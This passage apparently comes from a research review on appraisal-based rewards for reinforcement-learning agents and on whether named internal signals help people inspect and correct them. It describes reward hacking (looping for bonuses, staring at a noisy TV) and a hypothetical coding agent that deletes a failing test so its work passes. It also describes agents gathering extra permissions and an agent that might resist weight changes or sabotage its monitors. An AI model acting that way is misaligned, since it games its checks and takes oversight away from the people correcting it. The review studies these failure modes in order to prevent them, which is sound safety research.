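In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for errors in predicting the results of their own actions. With no other reward, one version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games, perhaps because game designers put new things where they want players to go. But in Pong, the agents' games kept getting longer while their scores levelled off, because the agents had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

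Randomness causes a worse problem. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found that room, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

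They show this result only as a graph, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose the television has 30 equally likely channels. Even an agent with a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/30, so every switch has a surprise of ln 30, or about 3.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, switching channels forever gives a total discounted reward of 3.4 / (1 − 0.99), or about 340. Burda and colleagues multiplied curiosity by 0.01 when they combined it with the score in some Atari games. Even with that weight, the television would give a reward of about 3.4, compared with 1 for the goal.

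Researchers have known about this problem since 1991. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose first remedy was to reward an agent as its prediction errors shrink. Errors in predicting a television's random images never shrink, so watching it soon stops earning reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of this idea, but still describes reliable exploration around such distractions as an open problem. Ignoring what the agent can't control doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent with a remote can control the television. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television through a maze and can watch it at any time. Only one of the curiosity bonuses compared there did better than no bonus (0.9 versus 0.85).

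Novelty can also attract agents to danger. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the 2026 grid-world study, included agents with a common novelty bonus called random network distillation. These agents succeeded in 6% of episodes in one world with lava and in none in another, while agents without the bonus succeeded in every episode in both.

Burda and colleagues found that agents rewarded for curiosity avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. An agent rewarded for expectedness would instead have a reason to go back there, or never to leave.

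The grid-world formula for anticipation creates a similar incentive, because a robot that never moves can score 1 on every step by correctly predicting that it will receive nothing. If this score has a weight of 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.2 / 0.01, or 20. A robot that delivers a package in three steps for a reward of 10, predicting perfectly throughout, gets only about 10.4, because the bonus stops when the task ends.

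*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* offers some evidence about certainty, a related appraisal. It describes an attempt to produce compulsive checking by penalising agents for uncertainty about their next action. The agents checked less than usual, because the penalty rewarded decisiveness. A coding agent with the same penalty might rerun its tests less often.

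### Relevance and progress

Sequeira and colleagues' formula gives a relevance of 0.5 when a robot is one step from its goal. If the designer adds relevance to the reward with a weight of 0.3, the robot earns 0.15 for each step it waits there. Waiting forever is worth 15, but entering a goal worth 10 brings only 10.3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, also warns that bonuses given on every step can favour longer episodes and delay finishing.

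A penalty for low relevance would avoid this problem. The robot would lose 0.15 for each step it waited, so it would have an incentive to finish. But if the goal were far away, the same penalty would give it an incentive to end the episode any way it could, including by driving into something.

A designer might instead reward progress, a natural way to turn goal congruence into a reward. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a bonus for getting closer but no matching penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) also describes a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

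Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 10, its discount factor is 0.99, and it earns a bonus of 1 for each step nearer. Finishing now brings 10 + 1 = 11. But the agent could step away, which earns nothing, then step back and earn 1, and repeat this forever:

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7

The loop is worth more than four times as much as finishing, although the agent never completes the task.

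*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this kind of bonus in two small grid worlds, one with a wall to get past and one with a line of lava. The bonus contained useful information about where the goal was, but none of the 20 agents with the bonus learned either task, and nearly all of their test episodes contained loops. Without the bonus, 19 of 20 agents learned.

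### Coping potential

Some definitions of coping potential reward an agent for gathering control. For example, a coding agent that can make any one of eight different edits has 3 bits of empowerment. If it gets permission to make any one of 1,024, it has 10 bits, whether or not the extra permissions help it fix a bug. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a robot rewarded for power would have a reason to park at the top of a staircase, where one of its actions would be disastrous.

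In the grid-world study, an agent can raise its coping potential by keeping threats out of view, either by staying away from them or by facing the other way. In the main test, the agent chooses between two equally distant goals. One lies behind a corridor lined with lava. The other has an open approach but is worth only 15% as much. The study penalized low coping potential and measured how often agents chose the more valuable goal.

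| Weight of the penalty | Chose the valuable goal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no penalty | 0.73 |
| Agent that uses appraisals, no penalty | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 |

The smallest penalty may have had no effect, since 0.43 is within the margin of error of 0.53. But with the largest penalty, no agent chose the valuable goal. The study counts these runs as successes because the agents still reached a goal, and describes the result as avoidance rather than incompetence. A designer who tracked only the success rate would miss the loss of 85% of the available value. The penalty also didn't make the agents safer, because ordinary agents in this world never died in the lava.

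The appraisal itself seems to have caused the avoidance. Nearly all the avoidance disappeared when the study kept the penalty's size and frequency but shuffled the appraisal scores, replaced them with random numbers or used a different appraisal.

The agents stayed 6.6 squares from the nearest threat on average, compared with 4.4 for ordinary agents, so distance explains at least part of their higher scores. They may also have learned to turn away from threats, but the study recorded their routes and distances, not where they looked. A three-dimensional version used a 45° field of view, which should make looking away easier. But agents there avoided the threats even without a penalty, so that experiment couldn't show an effect of the penalty.

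The study also reversed the penalty, so that agents lost reward when threats were out of view. With the largest weight, 70% of episodes in one lava world and all episodes in another ended in death. The study attributes this to reckless threat-seeking, but some of these agents may have been ending the episode to stop the penalties.

Removing a faulty appraisal reward doesn't always fix the agent. After the reversed penalty was removed, the death rate fell to zero. But after the ordinary penalty was removed and training continued, agents chose the valuable goal only 20% of the time. They had learned to take the safe route, which still worked, so they rarely discovered that the other route was better.

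Extra reward for taking the avoided route didn't help either, because the agents never took that route and so never received the reward. A temporary penalty on the safe route, which faded to zero during training, did work. Afterwards, agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time. Correcting only the reward could therefore leave the behaviour in place, and an engineer may also have to make the agent try what it has learned to avoid.

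### A bonus that cancels out

The loop in the earlier example pays because the agent gains a bonus for stepping nearer but loses nothing for stepping away. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that removes this incentive. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is usually a guess at how promising it is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives:

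F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up like this:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way. The last term also vanishes if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends, or if the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This is potential-based shaping, and it meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for a proxy that an agent can't game.

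Suppose the potential in the earlier example is minus the distance to the goal. Finishing raises it from −1 to 0, for a bonus of 1. Stepping away earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. Repeating these two steps forever earns a discounted total of exactly 1, the same as finishing.

| Reward | Finish now | Step away and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 | 0 |
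| Task plus 1 for each step nearer | 11 | 49.7 |
| Task plus potential-based bonus | 11 | 1 |

Finishing keeps its lead of 10. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses, as the step back does here, but no policy gains an advantage by looping. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, although others can be safe in particular ones.

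*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses guidance from a model that interprets images and text, points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong. This is useful for appraisals because their formulas are often wrong.

However, the guarantee only covers which policy is best, and an agent may learn that policy slowly or never. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. It didn't speed up learning, and early in training it more than doubled the share of episodes that ended in lava, from 0.225 to 0.533. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero. An agent halfway to the goal therefore got an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses would add up to the same total over the whole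 episode either way, but the agent hadn't learned that yet.

A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles helped agents find the gap in the lava. But in the world with a wall, when agents could see only a 5 × 5 area, three of ten never learned the task, though all ten learned it without a bonus. The grid-world formulas for relevance and congruence ignore walls too, so they would probably make poor potentials.

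Many appraisals also depend on the agent's own value estimates or action probabilities, which change as it learns. Potentials can change during training, for example on a fixed schedule, without affecting which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma warns that if they depend on the agent's internal quantities, the best policy for the original task is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Most of Zhang and colleagues' appraisals depend on such quantities, as does certainty in the grid-world study.

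### Converting other rewards

A designer who already has a novelty bonus may not know what potential would produce it. Forbes and colleagues get around this with potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and on the last step of the episode a penalty cancels them all, with each amount scaled up to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 received ten steps before the end adds 1 / 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11, to the penalty. The bonuses can still draw the agent towards unfamiliar places early in training, but collecting more of them brings no benefit in the long run. A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), can cancel each bonus sooner, such as ten steps after the agent receives it.

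They tested both methods, GRM and PBIM, in a world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At one setting, agents with no novelty bonus never learned the task. Agents with an ordinary bonus learned it, but took 62 steps per episode because they kept stopping to collect more of it. Agents using GRM with a ten-step delay took 38 steps. Agents using PBIM took 51 steps with a version that subtracted the average bonus, and didn't learn the task without that adjustment.

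The methods did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and episodes are long. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PBIM never scored a point, although the researchers ran each version only once. They attribute the failure to how much the delayed penalty for each bonus grows. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start becomes a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. GRM did score, but less than the ordinary bonus. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero also failed, because performance fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

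The 2025 paper proposes a different method, in which the agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. The method changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. A version that phased in these corrections beat the ordinary bonus. But the proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate, which they aren't early in training, and that training won't settle on a policy that one small change would clearly improve.

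These conversions also have limits that better engineering won't remove. PBIM and GRM require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Forbes and colleagues note that this excludes most rewards for empowerment, which is one of the more worrying appraisals to reward.

They also can't repair a bad task reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies from existing data, points out that preserving the best policy is useful only if the original reward describes ideal behaviour. If the coding agent's task reward favours deleting the failing test, potential-based shaping will leave that incentive in place.

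### Set-points

Potential-based shaping prevents an appraisal from changing what the agent should do in the long run. A designer might want the appraisal to change this, for example so that the agent keeps enough control to do its job but doesn't seek more. Homeostatic reward is one way to try this. The agent does best by keeping a variable near a set-point, as a thermostat does with temperature.

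Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in a theory of how animals meet their bodily needs, define the reward as the reduction in distance from the set-point. If D(s) is that distance in state s, a move from s to s′ earns:

reward = D(s) − D(s′)

This resists loops, because moving one unit away costs 1 and moving back earns only 0.99 after discounting. Over an endless episode, the rewards add up to:

D(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(s₁) + γD(s₂) + γ²D(s₃) + …]

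The agent therefore gets the most reward by keeping its future distances small. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward can change which policy is best. That is its purpose, but it also means an agent can game the reward.

The grid-world study offers some evidence that limits help, although it used diminishing rewards instead of a set-point. To model compulsive checking, it gave agents a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. When the bonus was the same for every visit, agents ignored small bonuses, but larger ones trapped them in an endless loop and their success rate fell to zero. The study then halved the bonus after each visit, which capped the total. Agents still checked more when the starting bonus was larger, but they completed the task at all but the highest bonus level.

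A set-point for coping potential would remove the direct reward for having too much control. If the target is 0.6, a score of 0.9 is as bad as a score of 0.3. But an agent that expects its control to vary might still gather extra permissions in case it has too little control later. And if the score depends on which threats the agent observes, the agent could reach 0.6 by choosing which ones to observe.

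The right level also depends on the task. On a very hard bug, the coding agent's coping potential might correctly be 0.1, which is useful information for its supervisor. A set-point of 0.6 would bring back the incentives for choosing easier bugs and for wishful thinking.

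## Do named internal signals help people inspect and correct an agent?

An agent has no incentive to manipulate an appraisal that is only logged and never used to train it. But the log is worth keeping only if it helps people understand and change the agent, and few researchers have tested whether appraisals do this. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, a survey revised in May 2026, still lists computing appraisal variables among the field's significant challenges. Until researchers can compute these variables reliably, they can't test whether displaying them helps people.

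The closest evidence comes from two other methods of labeling an agent's internal signals in human terms. One splits the agent's forecast of reward into named parts, and the other makes the agent base its decisions on named concepts.

### Splitting value into named parts

Many rewards are sums. The designer of a coding agent might add up separate rewards for passing tests, following instructions, saving time and writing readable code. Normally the agent receives only the total, and learns a single value, Q(s, a), for each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the agent each reward separately, so that it learned a separate forecast for each type:

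Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent still picks the action with the highest total, but a person can now see what it is trading off. Suppose the coding agent is about to delete the failing test instead of reporting the problem.

| Reward type | Delete the test | Report the problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Following instructions | −4 | 1 | −5 |
| Saving time | 3 | 1 | +2 |
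| Readable code | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | +3 |

This table is much more useful to a supervisor than four appraisal scores that all look excellent. It covers the options the agent compared and shows conflicting goals separately instead of averaging them. But it has a row for instructions only because the designer rewarded the agent for following them. If the reward had covered only tests and time, the table would make deletion look harmless.

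With a dozen reward types, the table would also be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, then the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Here the disadvantages add up to 6, and the advantage from passing tests is 7, which is enough to outweigh them on its own. The explanation then needs only two rows, which show that the agent prefers deletion because of the tests and despite the instructions.

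The named forecasts also have to describe what the agent will do, and with some methods they don't. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, in a small grid with gold and treasure. The agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold forecast was based on fetching the gold next, while its treasure forecast was based on taking the treasure. The total for hitting the wall counted both, even though taking the treasure would have ended the episode with no gold.

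Their own method first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, then moves every forecast towards the same future:

Q_c(s, a) → r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here c is a reward type and r_c is the reward of that type. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that these forecasts converge to the correct ones if the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. They did not prove this for neural networks, though the forecasts were very accurate in the grid.

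Splitting the forecasts also exposed two faults that a single total would have hidden. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, a well-trained agent based its choices almost entirely on shaping rewards, which the designer adds to speed up learning. The crash penalty hardly affected its choices, even close to the ground. In the hybrid agent, some forecasts for pure penalties were hugely positive, although penalties can't add up to more than zero. The researchers traced this error to the program that adjusts the network during training.

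### What people learned from the parts

These were experts examining their own agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tried the same kind of display on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies.

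At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it attacked. One group also saw bars showing the agent's forecasts for six types of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a forecast. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

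Only the group with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw the bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the benefit of the maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

In the result most relevant to inspection, the agent expected large penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies and would almost never hit an ally. This happened because it had learned its forecasts while still making random moves, some of which hit allies. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If about half the participants saw the bars and the bars made no difference, all eight would have seen them about once in 256 times. Still, only about one in eight of the participants who saw the bars noticed the fault, even with a 20-minute tutorial and several minutes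 for each decision.

The displays helped much less with prediction. Accuracy varied a lot from turn to turn, and no group improved with practice. On three turns, the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both displays complained that they couldn't work out which factor mattered, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On another turn, the agent chose its target partly to protect its own health, and everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong.

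Six appraisal scores might likewise help a supervisor explain a strange decision afterwards without helping them predict the next one.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can identify an agent's priorities. It compared reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into named parts, with summaries of the agent's behaviour at decisive moments. Decomposition was generally more useful, although the summaries also helped when two agents' priorities were nearly the same. This is probably the best evidence that named parts help people infer something like an agent's values.

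None of these participants tried to correct an agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that explanations based on reward may help laypeople understand an agent, but that acting on those explanations requires further steps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) lists several later projects that combine decomposition with other explanations. Designers are closer than laypeople to being able to correct agents this way, since *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes using separate value estimates to find out why training is failing and choose a remedy.

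### Deciding through named concepts

Reward decomposition names an agent's goals but not what the agent perceives. A concept bottleneck model addresses this gap in two stages. The first turns raw input, such as an image, into named concepts, and the second makes a decision using only those concepts.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent starts with a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree that people can read. In all nine games, the agents did about as well as ordinary deep-learning agents or better.

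In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read their agent's decision tree, they found that it mostly ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable guide.

To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the concept agents' and ordinary agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps hadn't revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing properly.

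The researchers corrected the problem simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training agents without it. These agents could play both versions of the game.

This is a good example of a named variable leading to a successful correction, but the people who corrected the agent had designed it and knew the game well. They also had nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. A coding agent's "coping potential" is much harder to extract than a paddle's height, and there is no memory address to check it against.

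### When a variable carries more than its name

The case for bottlenecks depends on each concept carrying only the information its name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained a network to report the probability that a picture of a handwritten digit showed a 4 and the probability that it showed a 5. They then trained a second network to decide from those two probabilities alone whether the digit was odd or even.

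The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both questions was always no. The second network should therefore have been guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, but it got 69%.

The extra information was in the exact probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 1 does, so the first network might give it a 3% chance of being a 4 and give the 1 a 0.1% chance. Both round to "not a 4", but the difference is a clue to which digit it is. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as:

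I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the answer to the task, and I is mutual information. The model's version contains information about the answer that the true concept doesn't.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, but the model had named variables for only two. A model using only those two facts should rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. This one did so 99.9% of the time, because training had also encoded information about the third fact in the variables named after the other two.

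The same could happen to a coding agent that learns to compute its appraisals while training on its task. Suppose the list leaves out compatibility with norms, but the agent does better if it can tell which files are off limits. Its coping potential might end up at 0.41 for ordinary files and 0.43 for protected ones. A supervisor would read both as "about 0.4", but the part of the agent that chooses actions could use the difference. EMA and EEGS are less prone to this problem because designers wrote their formulas and training can't change them.

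Mahinpei and colleagues examined several remedies:

- Training the concepts first, without the task, doesn't stop leakage. The digit experiment already did this.
- Spare unnamed variables could hold the missing information, but they didn't reliably pick it up, and the named variables still leaked.
- Making the variables uncorrelated leaves other kinds of dependence between them, so one concept could still be predicted from another's variable.
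- Rounding each probability to yes or no removes the fine differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also ties leakage to unrounded values. But even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information between them.

Rounding would also remove useful information from appraisals. Coping potentials of 0.4 and 0.1 would both become "low", although the agent might need help only at 0.1. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training the variables to share as little information as possible and having experts refine the list of concepts. They also use leakage to check the list. If the unrounded values predict the answer much better than the rounded ones, the list probably lacks an important concept.

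Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been too hostile to leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. In a test on identifying birds from 22 named features, a model with almost no leakage was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with 500 extra unnamed variables. The second model identified the named features almost as well as the first.

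Some leaky models hardly respond when a person corrects a concept, which is a serious fault. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy replaces the model's concepts with the true ones during training and penalises any mistakes that remain in the final answer. The model with 500 extra variables was trained this way, and its answers improved as people corrected more of its concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five variables that mattered most to each of its answers were also in the top five for the model that hardly leaked, compared with 2.0 for a version without this training.

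That is a convincing defence of leaky models as tools that experts can correct, but a weaker one for someone trying to find out what an agent values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list couldn't fully explain its answers either. But an inspector looking for a motive that nobody thought to name would want to know what was in the other 500 variables. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage could help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

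### Byrnes's value predictors

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, proposes using named value forecasts to control agents. He sees two problems with agents that have a single value function. A high value doesn't show why the agent favors a plan, so a plan to sabotage its monitors could score the same as a harmless one. And when designers change the reward, the agent's values take a long time to adjust.

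Byrnes illustrates the delay with a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired. They might stop telling jokes fairly soon, but keep watching football for months before realizing they had only ever watched it to fit in.

In the proposal, designers choose a set of meaningfully different rewards, and the agent learns a separate predictor for each. It adds up the predictions to compare plans, so at first it behaves exactly as it would with a single value. But designers can change how the predictions combine, which immediately changes how the agent compares plans.

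In the coding agent's table, doubling the weight on following instructions gives deletion a total of 4 and reporting 6, so the agent reports the problem without further training. Any weight above 1.6 would have the same effect. Byrnes also suggests rules other than a weighted sum, such as judging each plan by its lowest prediction. Deletion would then score −4 and reporting 1.

Byrnes points out that the agent also has a learned policy, which determines which actions occur to it, and that this policy would adapt only gradually, so the agent might still do some things out of habit. He thinks this is probably acceptable, because a dangerous agent would be inventing new plans and would almost certainly consult its values while doing so. That is plausible for an agent that deliberates, but a routine like deleting failing tests could also become a habit.

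The predictions can also be out of date, because each one assumes that the agent will later behave as it did under the old weights. If they are accurate for that old behaviour, the agent's new choices should be at least as good by the new weights as its old behaviour, but they may not be the best available until it learns again.

One reader of the proposal argued that the delay mostly affects agents that don't plan, since an agent that predicts outcomes and evaluates them afresh would adjust immediately. Byrnes replied that both kinds of agent vary too much for such a simple contrast. Other readers pointed to existing work, particularly successor features, a method that already lets an agent re-evaluate its actions when the reward changes. Since part of the proposal already works, it is more credible, though less original.

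Two further problems are harder to solve with better engineering. Designers can train a predictor only for something they can measure, and it is easier to measure whether tests passed than whether the user is better off. And an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to stop people from changing the weights, because the change would make it worse at achieving its current goals. Named predictors might help people notice such a plan, but they don't remove the agent's reason for making it.

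### Changing a goal, a weight or a value

Someone who dislikes what a named variable shows can change the goal behind it or how much it affects the agent's decisions, or override its current value. Each correction places a different requirement on the variable.

To change a goal, an engineer has to trace the variable back to that goal, and the variable has to change when the goal does. EMA does this automatically, but a learning agent usually needs more training. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because that earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby, and agents trained with it completed the level.

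Named concepts made that reward easy to write but didn't make it safe. In a skiing game, the same researchers rewarded agents according to their distance from the next two flags, to encourage skiing between the flags. The agents stopped between the flags until the researchers added a reward for speed.

Changing a weight is faster, but the variable has to feed into the decision separately from the others, and its scale has to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' conduciveness score drifts towards neutral as the learning rate falls, so doubling its weight would have less effect late in training than early on. Leakage is also a problem, because setting a variable's weight to zero doesn't stop the agent from using the information if another variable also carries it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle in Pong, the ball still carried almost the same information, which was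 fine because they wanted the agent to use the ball. But if an engineer removed a variable because the agent shouldn't use the information at all, the fix would fail if another variable carried almost the same information.

Overriding a value corrects a single decision. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray and sets that concept to "present" before the model makes its diagnosis. This works only if the decision depends on the variable and the model responds to the new value as an expert would. The radiologist also has to know the right value, which is easier for bone spurs than for coping potential. An engineer could at least check a signal such as "estimated chance that the next fix works" against how often fixes work.

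Training a model on overrides can even make an internal variable represent a particular feature. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and, during part of its training, set 22 of its internal variables to the true values of the 22 bird features. The training did not reward the network for predicting the features, but its answers still improved when people supplied the right values, and the variables came to track the features moderately well even when no one set them.

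Designers could try this with appraisals, but they would first have to decide how the agent should respond to each override. Suppose the coding agent gives a planned edit to a protected test file a goal relevance of 0.05, and its supervisor raises this to 0.9 to make the agent more careful. Goal relevance doesn't indicate whether the edit would help or harm the goal, so the agent might leave the file alone or make the edit its top priority.

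## Do language models already track appraisal-like quantities?

Any appraisals that a language model tracks must come from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well and gives answers that people prefer.

Suppose a user tells the coding agent that their manager unfairly blamed them for a broken release. To reply sensibly, the model has to infer the user's appraisals, namely that the event was unpleasant and that someone else was responsible. The model may also have an internal estimate of how its own bug fix is going, and only that estimate could help a supervisor find out what the agent is pursuing. A model could be very good at inferring other people's appraisals without having such an estimate.

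It can be hard to tell whether an emotion representation inside a network relates to the model's own character or to the user. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's models uses the same emotion vectors for both.

### Appraisals of people in a text

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) examines how models infer the emotions of people they read about. Jonathan Gratch, one of EMA's developers, is a coauthor. The study used an existing collection of 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The people who wrote them had chosen the emotion they felt from a list of 13 and rated the event on 23 appraisals, including how pleasant it was, how sudden or predictable it was, and whether they or someone else had caused it.

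The researchers used ten open models to label the emotion in each description. They then analysed only the cases where the model's label matched the person's, so their results don't cover cases where a model got the emotion wrong.

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. For each appraisal, Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer:

estimated rating = v · x + b

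Here v · x is a weighted sum of the model's activity x at the last word of the prompt, using weights v that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The probes failed in the early layers but worked well towards the end of the network.

The weights v also give a direction in the model's activity, so the researchers could shift the activity along it and see whether the inferred emotion changed. But the appraisals are correlated. If events that other people cause are mostly unpleasant, a probe for "someone else caused this" will partly detect unpleasantness, and shifting the activity along its direction might produce anger just by making the event seem worse.

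Tak and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting from each direction the part that a weighted sum of the other 22 could reproduce. As a simplified example, suppose the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the direction for "someone else caused this" is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the overlap, (−0.6, 0), from the second direction leaves (0, 0.8). Adding the original second direction would lower the estimate of pleasantness by 0.6, but adding the remainder would not change it.

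They added these isolated directions at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with 16 layers.

| Change at layer 9 | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More "someone else caused this" | Anger |
| Less "someone else caused this" | Guilt |
| More pleasant | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt and anger |

Appraisal theory predicts all of these changes. The result for pleasant events caused by someone else is less clear, because the paper reports more pride in its text but more joy in a figure caption. The theory would predict joy, since people usually feel proud of things they did themselves.

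The match with theory also depends on the layer. The same changes gave psychologically odd results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers, which do most of the emotion processing, overwrite any earlier change, and that the directions for emotions and appraisals have become unrelated by the final layers. This explanation is plausible, but they tested these interventions in only one model.

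They also acknowledge that the appraisals may only accompany the emotions, or that the emotion may come first. The model could infer "anger" directly from an insult and assign blame afterwards, as critics suspect people do when they answer questionnaires. The interventions show that changing an appraisal direction can change the emotion the model names, but not that the model normally uses appraisals to infer the emotion.

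### Naming the emotion without the appraisal

If models did infer emotions from appraisals, those that were good at inferring appraisals should also be good at inferring emotions. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 accounts of real events, averaging 95 words. The person who had lived through each event explained how they appraised it, rated 22 appraisals and chose the emotions they had felt. For 500 of the events, five other people read the account and tried to infer that person's answers.

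Six models did the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 predicted people's appraisal ratings slightly better than the human readers did, with errors of 0.357 and 0.365 compared with 0.389. Five of the six models also beat the human readers at naming negative emotions, though all six did worse on positive ones.

But the models that rated appraisals accurately were often not the ones that matched emotions well. PsyLLM, a model trained for counselling, had the most accurate appraisal ratings (an error of 0.349) and the second-worst score for matching each person's emotions.

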